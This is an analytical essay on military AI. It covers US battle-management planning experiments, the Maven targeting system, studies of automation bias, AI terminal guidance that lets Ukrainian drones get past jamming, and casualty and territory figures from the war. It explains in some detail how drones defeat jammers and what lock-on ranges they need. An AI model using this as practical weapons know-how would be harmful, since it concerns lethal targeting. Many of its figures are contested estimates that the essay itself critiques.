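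Generating more plans makes this problem worse. Two of the companies in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Henley also mentions a tool whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time, a rate that a single adjustment would have raised above 90%. At 70%, 1,800 of 6,000 plans would be invalid. A commander who needs one good plan gains little from having 300 unless the software can also rank them reliably.

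DASH 3 is the only one of these experiments in which AI clearly beat people on quality, by 97% to 48% (Henley, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). Ohlund himself gave most of the caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The figures compare the best of several tools with the human planners in general. The organisers chose problems outside the participants' normal training, including what to do about a strange electromagnetic signal and how to protect a drifting navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

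Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing material, including spreadsheets showing how likely each missile or jammer was to succeed. The developers of the winning tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the text into a form their software could use. The human planners had no such help and forgot some of the material under pressure. A staff with a well-organised reference sheet might have done better than 48%.

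But planners in real wars do face unfamiliar problems with too little time, so the conditions were realistic even though they were unfair to people. The result is good evidence that a well-prepared tool can help an inexperienced staff that has too much to read, but much weaker evidence that the tool would outperform an experienced staff on a routine strike. Henley also doesn't say how many people took part, or whether the graders knew which plans came from software.

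First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who had been sceptical, described some of the AI plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. Building on AI plans in this way seems closer to how a staff would use the tools than a contest between people and machines. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

### Scarlet Dragon

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a headquarters for forces that deploy at short notice, began an exercise called Scarlet Dragon in 2020. General John Cogbill, then newly assigned to the corps, described the original version in a speech reported by MeriTalk (2024). Software searched images of wide areas for possible targets, and the corps sent these digitally to whoever would shoot. The corps developed the Maven Smart System through these exercises. The exercises have since grown. *Scarlet Dragon links military,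 industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters* (St Clair, 2025) describes one in December 2025 at which soldiers, airmen, marines and companies tested drones and drone defences while sharing targeting data through Maven.

*Building the Tech Coalition*, a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is the source of the claim that about twenty people using Maven matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 staff that handled fleeting targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeat the claim in *What is Human in Judgment?* and add that the corps cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. That figure may describe the reduction in staff rather than time, since 2,000 divided by twenty is also 100.

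This comparison is much looser than the one in DASH. The two cells never worked on the same targets. One was fighting a war and the other was in an exercise some two decades later, after changes in communications, sensors and precision weapons that would have allowed a smaller staff anyway. A headcount of the cell also omits the engineers who maintain the software and the agencies that supply its images. Still, it is hard to attribute the whole saving to these differences. Even if the true figure were 200 people rather than 20, a headquarters could do the same work with a much smaller team, which is easier to move and hide.

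It is less clear how much of the saving comes from AI. Defense One (2023) covered an offshoot of Scarlet Dragon at CENTCOM, where the time saved came from automating routine chores, such as copying and pasting and checking that the right people had received an email, rather than from searching video for targets. Everyone could also see where information came from, which made contradictions easier to sort out.

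That fits the 2003 attempt to kill Saddam Hussein, when staff work, not the flight, took most of the hour. But much of this routine work needs only a shared database and ordinary automation. An army might get a good part of the benefit from the workflow without the image recognition.

The corps' ultimate goal is to help a commander handle 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to the CSET report cited in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Nobody has yet reported achieving this. If all twenty members of the cell shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, so the system's value would depend on how well people judge a machine's advice in about a minute.

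### How people use a machine's advice

People sometimes trust a machine's advice more than its reliability justifies, which is called automation bias, or reject it when it deserves trust, which is called algorithm aversion. People have died from both mistakes. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The causes included errors by the automated identification system and an established habit of leaving decisions to the automatic settings.

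In the largest experiment on the subject, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). Each person had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Participants did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to look.

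In most rounds an adviser then offered an opinion, and the person could keep or change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether its advice was right. They measured how often people switched answers.

People with a moderate background in AI, scored on knowledge, familiarity and experience, were the most likely to change their minds on an AI's advice. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a beginner's bubble, in which people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and experts trust it about the right amount.

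The rise and fall is fairly convincing, but the rate of switching can't show who trusted the AI the right amount. The experts switched less often than the novices, whom the authors describe as averse to AI. Members of the public averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by accepting advice, so many of the switches may have been sensible.

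In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had some military training, but few would have had any experience of real targeting. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets changed their answers after 14% of the advice they received, compared with 23% for the public. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been thoroughly tested as when it was still in training, but whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. Neither factor had much effect on the young people in the comparison group. On balance, the public agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the cadets disagreed.

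For their main test of automation bias, Kahn and colleagues kept only the easier rounds, where a careful person could verify the answer. This removes much of the problem of people guessing. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of these rounds, and the researchers concluded that cadets were less prone to misplaced trust. They suggest that military education and teaching about AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it.

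A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% right in practice, against 52% for the comparison group from the general public, and people who know the answer have less reason to take advice. The two groups also took the test three years apart, before and after ChatGPT's release, and the cadets were volunteers from one country while the comparison group came from nine. If skill protects people from bad AI advice, armies should worry most about AI that does things its operators can't do. In DASH 3, fewer than half of the human plans were valid, so the crews would probably have struggled to spot a bad plan from the software.

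The experiments probably understate automation bias in one respect, because participants used the AI only ten times and its advice was often wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied, because they stopped checking. An operator who has seen a system be right for three months is therefore more likely to miss its errors than a cadet who has just started using it. Reports of very rapid human approval in Gaza, some of them disputed, concern operators with that kind of long experience.

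### What a set task leaves out

DASH and Scarlet Dragon showed that software can produce options quickly and in bulk, and that a small staff can move targets through a digital process. The speed seems to carry over to war. In the 2026 war on Iran, American commanders reportedly received through Maven in minutes what used to take hours or days. Other experimental results are harder to apply to war because of what the exercises leave out.

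The biggest omission is an enemy who adapts. Henley's accounts of DASH mention no opposing team that tried to deceive the software. A real opponent would put out decoys, change radio habits and study which targets the other side hits first. Software that always proposes the best weapon for a given target may also become predictable, which an enemy could learn to exploit. When Syrian troops gave up their phones, Turkey lost an advantage that faster planning would not have restored.

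Ruzic (2026) states in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* that, as a general rule, results from controlled tests match combat results poorly once an enemy uses countermeasures. He does not measure this effect, and his larger purpose is to argue for faster American procurement. But the reasoning is sound for any test in which the enemy's behaviour is fixed in advance.

The Air Force is aware of the problem with simple test scenarios. *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Henley, Air Combat Command, 2026) reports that the rules of engagement changed partway through the latest DASH experiment, in July 2026. Henley quotes Ohlund on game theory and on moving beyond "simple, reactive scenarios". She gives no speed or accuracy figures, so we can't tell whether the earlier results held up in the harder test.

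Wargames, in which players act out both sides of a conflict, could in principle supply the missing opponent. The Air Force wants AI agents that can represent every unit in a game and play against people or each other. But its head of studies and analysis, Eliahu Niewood, said in November that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate" (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). Niewood hopes AI could help by imitating particular commanders. Until someone checks these imitations against real commanders' decisions, though, beating them would be weak evidence of an ability to beat an actual enemy.

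The exercises also start from good data. Everyone in DASH 3 received verified figures, and Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes present as fact. Giving a model a fixed, checked set of facts is a well-known way to prevent them. The simulation largely left out weather, the source of Claude's example of a subtle error, and staff added its effects by hand as closed airfields and delays. In war, somebody would have to repeat the winning team's data cleaning every time the situation changed, working from reports that contradict one another.

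*From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) lists poor or missing data among the common reasons why AI projects fail to reach operational use, and notes that an enemy can attack every step from data collection onwards. It also gives an older example of a decision aid, a simple geometric rule that British controllers used in the Second World War to steer fighters towards German bombers. The rule raised the interception rate to about 90% when the controllers knew the bombers' altitude, so its success depended on the quality of the altitude data from radar and observers.

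DASH 2 crews had a given set of aircraft and weapons, so the tools did work within limits, but the problems lasted an hour or less. A plan that uses the best missiles early looks as good as one that saves them, because the exercise ends before anyone runs short. Eight missiles can destroy at most about eight targets, however many plans a staff makes for them, so faster planning helps most when a force has more weapons than it can find uses for. That describes the first days of a well-prepared air campaign much better than the third year of a war of attrition.

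Leaving out fatigue could bias the results in either direction. The organisers put crews under time pressure, but a stressful hour is very different from a month of night shifts. Tired planners forget more and make more mistakes, and software doesn't tire, so the tools might look better in a long war than they did in Las Vegas. But tired officers are also worse at checking the software's work. If its errors are subtle, more of them will get through, and the extra speed will mean more strikes based on bad plans.

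## AI guidance for drones and electronic warfare in Ukraine

In Ukraine, AI has had to work against an enemy that adapts, which the exercises left out. It has mainly been used to get small drones through radio jamming. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov says drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*), so even a modest rise in how often they hit would matter a great deal. The size of that rise depends on how much AI guidance improves a drone's performance and on how many drones have it. There are better figures for the improvement than for the number of drones equipped.

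### How jamming cuts the link

An ordinary FPV drone depends on two radio links. One carries the pilot's commands to the drone, and the other carries the camera picture back. A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies of one of these links so the receiver can't pick out the real signal.

Radio power falls with the square of distance, which favours the closer transmitter. If a drone is 5 kilometres from its pilot and 200 metres from a jammer of equal power, the jammer is 25 times closer and its noise reaches the drone 625 times stronger than the pilot's commands. Radios can tolerate some noise, but a small portable jammer can still protect the vehicle that carries it. The fullest public account of these drones, Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS), describes Russian "protection bubbles" about 200 to 300 metres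 in radius around valuable equipment. Larger jammers with their own generators cover much wider areas.

Other problems also get worse near the target. As the drone descends, hills and buildings come between it and the pilot's antenna, so the link can fail without any jamming. The signal can lag by two or three seconds. A car travelling at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering toward a place the car has already left. Ukraine's own jammers often disrupt Ukrainian drones in the same airspace.

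Software that takes over only at the end of a flight can't help drones that crash before they reach the jamming bubble around a target. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) cites a 2024 complaint from the head of one Ukrainian manufacturer that Russia was placing its jammers along the front line rather than beside targets, which made it hard to keep the connection after launch. The report was published by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group.

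### How terminal guidance works

With terminal guidance, a drone doesn't need a radio link for the last part of its flight. The VGI-9 was one of the most widely used of these systems when CSIS interviewed drone makers. Before the mission, the pilot enters a PIN, which keeps Russian troops from using the targeting function if they capture the drone. The pilot then flies by hand to the target area, watching a video feed with a magnified inset and a signal-to-noise readout. If jamming starts on the way, a cruise control mode can hold the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area.

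Once the pilot has found and identified a target, they flip a switch to lock the system on to it. The software then follows that patch of the picture from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it. It doesn't need to know the target's position on a map, so jamming satellite navigation makes no difference. The pilot can still nudge the drone towards a weak spot in the armour while the radio link lasts, and the drone continues on its own if the link fails.

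The guidance module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law uses one algorithm to track the target and another to fly the drone, while a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as the target grows in the frame. The module cost about $50 to $100 when CSIS reported on it, and around $70 by October 2025, according to the trade publication DroneXL (2026).

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a company testing its drone in a field outside Kyiv. A pilot flew the drone towards a moving car and selected the car as the target. Once the system had locked on, he let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. The system takes over for about the last 500 metres.

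A pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters that he had struck what looked like a Russian tank from 20 kilometres away and could not have done it without AI guidance. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) also reports the industry's view that the software often needs improvement and that its performance depends on battlefield conditions.

Even when AI guidance works as intended, its accuracy is limited. Drone crews expect it to hit somewhere on a tank or trench, within what they call a "reasonable impact radius". A skilled pilot with a clear video feed can aim for the engine or the rear of the turret, which gives a small warhead a better chance of destroying the tank.

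A drone can also lose its target after locking on. Footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 loitering munition lock on to an armoured vehicle, then swerve into a pile of debris at the last moment. The cause isn't clear from the video, but a tracker that matches patches of an image may well fail this way when the target and its background look alike.

### Recognising a target, and what defeats recognition

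A simple tracker can lock onto a target without identifying it, so it will follow a bush as well as a tank. Object recognition software detects an object, classifies it as a truck, a gun or a person, and then tracks it. This helps a tired pilot notice a vehicle, and it can correct a badly placed mark. Mex said that his system had learned to recognize cars and motorcycles and would move the mark onto the car itself.

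Sources disagree about the range at which AI guidance can recognise targets. CSIS reports that this range has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and 2 kilometres in the best conditions. In May 2025, Stepanenko quoted a manufacturer who said, after almost two years of testing, that FPV cameras couldn't recognise targets at 500 metres.

Cameras may explain much of the difference. A camera with a 90-degree view sees a strip 1,000 metres wide at 500 metres. If the picture is 640 pixels across, a seven-metre tank covers four or five of them, too few for any model to identify reliably. A sharper camera or a narrower lens puts more pixels on the tank, which is why fitting one of these modules often means replacing the drone's cheap analogue camera with a digital one.

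Range matters because the pilot has to lock on before the drone enters the jamming bubble. A drone that can lock on from 500 metres can get past a jammer with a radius of 300 metres. To double that radius, the defender needs about four times the power, which drains batteries faster and makes the jammer easier to find. So in theory, the defender has to increase power proportionally more than the attacker increases lock range, as long as the pilot can see well enough to choose a target from further away.

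Fog, rain, snow, darkness and dense urban areas all make targets harder for AI to recognize. Both armies also set out inflatable tanks and fake guns. CSIS says AI can see through decoys and camouflage that fool people, but also lists them among the main things that confuse recognition software. Both claims can be true at different times, because a model may learn to spot a decoy from a few hundred examples before the enemy builds a different one.

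Ukrainian engineers therefore retrain their models constantly. Bondar told Breaking Defense, in *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, that developers often build datasets for one sector of the front and one type of drone, because a reconnaissance aircraft films a tank from a very different angle than an FPV drone does. The type of camera also matters.

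The clearest official figure is for software that analyses reconnaissance video on the ground rather than on a drone. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, models from its Avengers Labs platform, which has 5 million labelled battlefield frames, detect 70% of enemy equipment visible in video streams and take 2.2 seconds to detect each piece. That is very useful to analysts who can't watch every stream. But the ministry gives no false alarm rate, and most hours of video show no tank, so even a low rate could produce more false alarms than real finds.

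### AI inside electronic warfare

AI could also help jammers. A jammer must spread its limited power over a wide band if the drone's frequency is unknown. Concentrating 50 watts on 1 megahertz instead of spreading it over 100 makes the noise there 100 times stronger, which extends the jammer's reach tenfold in open air.

To jam a radio that changes frequency, a jammer has to detect the signal, work out what kind of radio sent it and retune before the radio hops again, which many radios do several times a second. A machine-learning classifier could help identify the radio when the sample is short and noisy. An adaptive jammer also tries different kinds of interference, monitors whether the drone's transmissions change, and learns which kind works. However, a jammer can also find and target a frequency using a list of known signals, so a fast, selective jammer doesn't necessarily use AI.

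There is very little public evidence that AI improves jamming in this war. *Smart weapons* mentions electronic warfare only as something that AI helps drones survive. KSE Institute (2026), a research body at the Kyiv School of Economics, lists target recognition, analysis of combined intelligence and navigation without satellites as priorities for AI, but not jamming. Neither gives a figure for how much a learned model improves a jammer's performance.

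Armies may have built AI systems for electronic warfare despite the lack of public evidence. Drone strikes produce video that can be published, but when jamming brings down a drone, observers can't see why it fell. Armies also have good reason to hide which signals they can recognise, because the enemy could respond by changing its radios. The evidence is too thin to tell whether AI gives either side's jammers an advantage.

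There is better evidence about the interception side of electronic warfare. Griselda, a Ukrainian system, transcribes intercepted Russian conversations, extracts names, places and equipment, and sends the results to Delta, where drone crews can see them on a map and fly over to check. Its founder told CSIS that it reduces human labour by an estimated 99%. The figure is believable for transcription, but it measures work saved rather than accuracy, and a mistranscribed village name would send a drone to the wrong place.

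More complete figures are available for sensors that listen for aircraft. Zvook, a network of microphones, uses a learned model to tell drones, helicopters and cruise missiles apart by sound. Each station costs about $500, and 1.6% of its alerts are false. When Russia fields a new type of drone, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to retrain the model. A radio classifier would also need new recordings each time the enemy changed its equipment, and changing a radio's settings is much quicker than building a new engine.

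### From 10–20% to 70–80%

According to Bondar's March 2025 CSIS study, autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. This is the most quoted figure about AI in this war.

The figure comes from Bondar's interviews with dozens of Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Bondar reports that people from several military organisations and companies agreed on it. Agreement between soldiers and manufacturers is some evidence for the figure, since soldiers have little reason to praise a device that wastes their drones. But the study doesn't give the number of flights, describe the jamming they faced, or compare similar missions with and without the software.

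The study's numbers don't quite fit together. It describes the improvement as three to four times, but the midpoints of its ranges, 15% without guidance and 75% with it, imply a fivefold gain. It also says that most small FPV missions succeed 10 to 15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50%. If guided drones hit 75% of the time whoever flies them, the gain depends heavily on the pilot's skill, since a weak pilot improves at least fivefold and a very good one may improve less than twofold.

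The hit rate depends even more on which drones are counted as attempts. The software acts only on drones that get close enough to lock on. For 75% of all launched drones to hit, at least 75% would have to get that close. Pilots without guidance who hit 15% of the time would then be losing at least four out of five of the drones that did. Heavy jamming could cause such losses, but the manufacturer who spoke to the Institute for the Study of War said crews struggled to bring quadcopters within range of a target at all. The 75% may therefore describe only drones that got close enough to lock on. If half of all drones get that close and 75% of those hit, the overall rate is about 38%, or two and a half times the manual rate of 15%.

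Later figures tend to support an estimate of about that size. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, claimed in September 2025 that its system made strikes two to four times more effective and raised costs by only about 10%, according to Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones*. He sells the system, but his claim is more modest than the CSIS figure. In May 2026, Forces News' *Ukraine is winning the AI drone race* reported that guidance can make even a novice four times as effective, but it did not give the source of the data. Four times a novice's 10 to 15% is 40 to 60%, about what a highly skilled pilot manages by hand.

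RBC-Ukraine, a news agency, cites a *Le Monde* report that the first ten test launches of The Fourth Law's module all hit. If the true hit rate were 75%, ten hits in a row would happen about 6% of the time, so the result suggests a high rate under test conditions. It is weak evidence of how the module would perform in a muddy field with heavy jamming.

Even the lower estimates make a big difference to a crew. If each drone has a 15% chance of hitting, the crew needs 15 drones for a 90% chance of at least one hit:

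1 − 0.85¹⁵ ≈ 0.91

If each drone has a 75% chance of hitting the target, two drones give a 94% chance of at least one hit. At 40%, the crew needs five drones for a similar chance. These calculations assume that each flight succeeds or fails independently, so they overstate the benefit of sending many drones. If a crew sends 15 drones on the same frequency and a jammer covers it, the fifteenth will probably fail for the same reason as the first.

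Guidance can save money even if it improves accuracy only slightly. If a guided drone costs 10% more, it lowers the cost per hit once the hit rate rises by more than a tenth, for example from 15% to above 16.5%. If Azhnyuk is right, guidance cuts the cost of the drones needed for each hit by 45% to 72%. Ukraine could therefore reasonably buy guidance in bulk without a careful trial, so its decision to buy is weak evidence of how well guidance works.

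### How many drones have it

Much better drones change little if an army has only a few of them. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, out of nearly 2 million, or about 0.5%. If guided drones hit 75% of the time and the rest 15%, the overall hit rate is 15.3%, a rise of 0.3 percentage points. Bondar cautioned that she could confirm only 10,000 and that the real total might be much higher, but even ten times as many would have raised the overall rate by only 3 points.

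She also estimated that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025. If guidance made those drones three to four times as effective and the other half stayed the same, the fleet would be 2 to 2.5 times as effective. With guidance on every drone, it would be three to four times as effective. Breaking Defense calculated that a million AI-guided drones, each three or four times as likely to hit, would mean "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power", which can't be right for a fleet of the same size.

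No one seems to have published the 2026 share of Ukrainian drones that use AI guidance, and the available reports conflict. DroneXL reported in October 2025 that AI guidance for the last stretch of flight was already standard across Ukraine's FPV fleet. A month later, Reuters reported dozens of such systems, some of them installed in thousands of drones. The ministry now counts more than 70 AI systems in use and more than 200 companies making AI-enabled drones. It says it aims to equip all drones at the front with AI, so the share must still be below 100%.

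President Zelensky says Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). If each of the 70 systems were in 5,000 drones, 350,000 drones would have one, or 3.5% of a year's production. This share may be too low, since production of the modules has probably grown since Reuters counted thousands. The phrase "standard practice" suggests half the fleet or more. The table repeats the calculation for several shares, first with the CSIS hit rate of 75% for guided drones and then with 45%, which is three times the manual rate, the middle of Azhnyuk's range.

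| Share of drones with guidance | Fleet hit rate if guided drones hit 75% | Fleet hit rate if guided drones hit 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (confirmed for 2024) | 15.3% | 15.2% |
| 3.5% (low estimate for 2026) | 17% | 16% |
| 25% | 30% | 23% |
| 50% (the 2025 aim, by Bondar's estimate) | 45% | 30% |
| 100% (the ministry's goal) | 75% | 45% |

In 2026, AI guidance could raise the hit rate across Ukraine's drone fleet by as little as 1 or 2 percentage points or as much as 30. To double the hit rate, Ukraine would need guidance on a quarter of its drones if the CSIS figure is right, or on half of them if the more cautious figure is right.

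Chips, better cameras and the time needed to fit them probably limit the share of drones with AI guidance more than money does. One company told CSIS that fitting its kit to a new type of drone took several weeks to a month, and China has banned the sale of key drone components to Ukraine. Ukraine's procurement agency signed contracts for about $8 billion of drones in the first half of 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026). Putting a $70 module in all 10 million drones would cost $700 million a year, less than 5% of spending at that pace.

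The other limit on AI guidance is that many drones no longer need it to withstand jamming. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. At most 30% of the Guard's drones therefore still have a radio link that can be jammed.

### Had the revolution arrived?

In June 2025 Stepanenko concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones on the battlefield at scale, and that promises of an immediate revolution were premature. Both armies had trouble with machine vision in 2024 and turned to fibre-optic drones. The manufacturer she quoted called the technology "raw" and said it worked "mediocrely" on the small drones used at the front. Less than three months earlier, the CSIS study had reported hit rates of 70 to 80%.

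*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 for FPV drones and to spring 2026 for "middle-strike" drones, fixed-wing aircraft that hit supply routes up to about 150 miles behind the front. Axe thinks AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem. In October, NPR found dozens of Ukrainian units using just one company's autonomous drone, made by The Fourth Law.

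Axe is probably right about fixed-wing drones. The manufacturer who was unimpressed by guidance on quadcopters also said that it normally worked on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances. Their effect on Russian supplies has to be judged from figures for the whole campaign. The National Guard's move to fibre is evidence against Axe on short-range drones, because units would have less reason to trail a cable if guidance had solved jamming there. But fibre also gives the pilot a clear picture until impact, so some units may prefer it for reasons unrelated to jamming.

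Stepanenko's June 2025 verdict also depended on her definition of AI. She classed locking on to an image as machine learning, and kept the term AI for drones that choose targets, adapt to conditions and cooperate in swarms. By that definition, the situation in autumn 2026 looks much more like that of summer 2025. A cheap component now does one part of a pilot's job, but McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, wrote in September that drones that select and attack targets on their own did not yet dominate the battlefield. She thought a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them was plausible within a few years.

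### What still needs a human

The ministry, the people who hosted NPR at The Fourth Law, and DroneXL all say that a person still chooses the targets of Ukraine's drones, though Stepanenko cites reports of a Russian model that picks targets without an operator's approval. DroneXL adds that Ukraine has people choose the targets for long-range strikes because those drones spend hours over areas where civilians live.

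One good reason for this is that recognition software has limits. The software in ZIR, a Ukrainian guidance kit, can identify tanks and artillery as well as civilian cars and minivans. It may always distinguish a minivan from a tank but still be unable to determine who is in the minivan.

However, human control ends earlier than the phrase "human in the loop" implies. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. If jamming has cut the link, nobody can call off the strike in that time, even if a child walks into view. ZIR can operate on its own for up to 3 kilometres, which takes nearly two minutes at the same speed. As lock ranges grow, pilots will have to decide from a blurrier image, and it will be older by the time the drone strikes.

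Pilots were still flying most drones in June 2026, according to the Reuters report *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (AsiaOne, 2026). Guidance over the last 500 metres of a 10-kilometre flight covers only 5% of the distance, so it saves pilot time mostly by reducing the number of launches needed per hit. At 100 km/h the flight takes six minutes, so a pilot who hits 15% of the time flies for about 40 minutes per hit, compared with about 13 minutes at a 45% hit rate.

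AI guidance also lets more people fly drones. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, whereas manual FPV flying takes many hours of practice. This helps an army more if it is short of experienced pilots.

Long-range strikes need far more preparation. The Lyutyi, a drone reportedly used in up to 80% of Ukraine's successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, could fly parts of its route on its own when CSIS studied it, but operators mostly handled the final approach. One operator described mission plans of 15 to 20 pages that covered air defences and included satellite pictures and a minute-by-minute schedule. The attack near Lyptsi in December 2024 used dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people still steered the machines remotely.

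Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, expects human approval to slow decisions down eventually. He told Reuters that AI systems could become faster than the people who approve their proposals. Pilots of the drones now at the front mostly lose time earlier, in getting a drone through the jamming and finding a target worth hitting.

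## Casualty, interception and territory figures from Ukraine

Hit rates describe single flights, and they can rise without the army doing any better. To judge whether drones have changed the course of the war, analysts use totals for the whole front, such as the casualties drones cause, the ground that changes hands and the number of attacking drones that defenders stop. In 2026 these totals moved sharply in Ukraine's favour. They are the best evidence against the view, encouraged by earlier drone wars, that the advantages drones bring stay modest or fade within weeks. But the totals are inconsistent, and in some months they differ even on which side gained ground. None of them separates the effect of AI from that of everything else that changed.

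### The drone share of casualties

Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) cites a report by the French Institute of International Relations (IFRI), which found that drones caused less than 10% of casualties in 2022 and up to 80% in 2025. Molloy (2026), in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, also gives about 80%, and attributes 60 to 70% of damaged or destroyed Russian equipment to small drones. The two 80% figures may well come from the same Ukrainian military data, so their agreement is little evidence that they are correct.

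Re: Russia, an analysis site, uses Ukrainian and British estimates to put Russia's killed and wounded at about 95,000 in 2022 and 415,000 in 2025. If IFRI's estimates of drones' share of casualties apply to Russian losses, drones caused fewer than 9,500 of them in 2022 and up to 332,000 in 2025, leaving about 85,000 for all other weapons in each year. On these numbers, drones caused casualties in addition to those from artillery and small arms, not in place of them. However, Molloy notes that Ukraine relied on FPV drones partly because it was short of shells, so with more shells, artillery might have caused some of the casualties that drones did.

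The share also depends on how Ukraine counts. Drone pilots film their strikes, and a Ukrainian programme gives units points for verified hits, which they can exchange for more equipment. Drone strikes are therefore much better recorded than shellfire, and units have a reason to report every one, so the 80% could be too high. It could also be too low, because when a drone finds a target and a howitzer hits it, the hit counts as the howitzer's. Molloy reports that drones supply 86% of Ukrainian commanders' targeting data.

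Either way, it measures drones rather than AI. Much of the rise probably came before AI guidance was common, since few of the drones Ukraine bought in 2024 are known to have had it.

### Casualty totals and recruitment

Ukraine's General Staff reported that 54,400 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded in October 2026, a record, and then 68,104 in November. Al Jazeera could not verify either side's casualty claims (*Russia lost 68,000 soldiers in November to gain 20sq km of Ukraine*, Grenada Chronicle, 2026, reprinted from Al Jazeera).

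Recruitment figures provide a partial check on the General Staff's count of Russian losses. *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) cites an estimate by the economist Janis Kluge, based on Russian finance ministry data, that the army signed up about 263,000 contract soldiers between January and September 2026, or 29,000 a month. By the General Staff's count, Russia lost more than 40,000 soldiers a month from July to October, and at least 242,000 from July to November. Recruitment at Kluge's rate would have replaced 145,000 of them. Unless many of the wounded returned, a force of around 700,000 would have shrunk by about 14% in those five months.

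A loss on that scale should reduce the number of attacks, and Russian assaults around Dobropillia, the main target of the offensive, did fall from 30 a day in October to 17 in November. Oddly, though, losses reached a record in November. Ukrainian drones may be killing more soldiers away from the assaults, on supply roads or in shelters, or the General Staff may be overcounting. The published figures aren't enough to tell which.

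### Who holds a village

Three groups publish many of the territory counts that journalists use: the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) in Washington, DeepState in Ukraine and Black Bird Group in Finland. They work mostly from videos and satellite pictures, which analysts match to places on a map.

Mapping territorial control was easier when both armies held continuous trenches. *Ukraine maps are back*, by the mapmaker behind warmapper, recalls drawing the front line down to individual rows of trees, and says drones have since made a firm, unbroken line unrealistic. Small groups now slip past enemy positions and hide. Meduza's *Russia and Ukraine are sending assault groups deep behind enemy lines* (2026) describes raids more than 10 kilometres deep and villages that changed hands several times a week. Mapmakers have to decide whether a few Russian soldiers hiding in a village put it under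 Russian control.

ISW's headline figure covers only ground that Russian forces control. ISW maps places that Russian troops have infiltrated but don't control on a separate layer, partly because, as ISW (2026) explains, Russia uses infiltration to feign a rapid advance. The headline figure for April 2026 was a net Russian loss of 116 square kilometres. DeepState recorded a Russian gain of 141 square kilometres in the same month, according to The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026).

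Most of the gap between the two headline figures comes from whether infiltrated ground is counted. Euromaidan Press' *ISW* (2026) reports that counting it changes ISW's figure from a Russian loss of 116 square kilometres to a gain of 28. That accounts for 144 of the 257 square kilometres between the figures. The other 113 must come from differences in evidence, timing and judgement. DeepState may wait longer than ISW before marking a village as Russian, so that in April it was still adding places ISW had marked in the winter.

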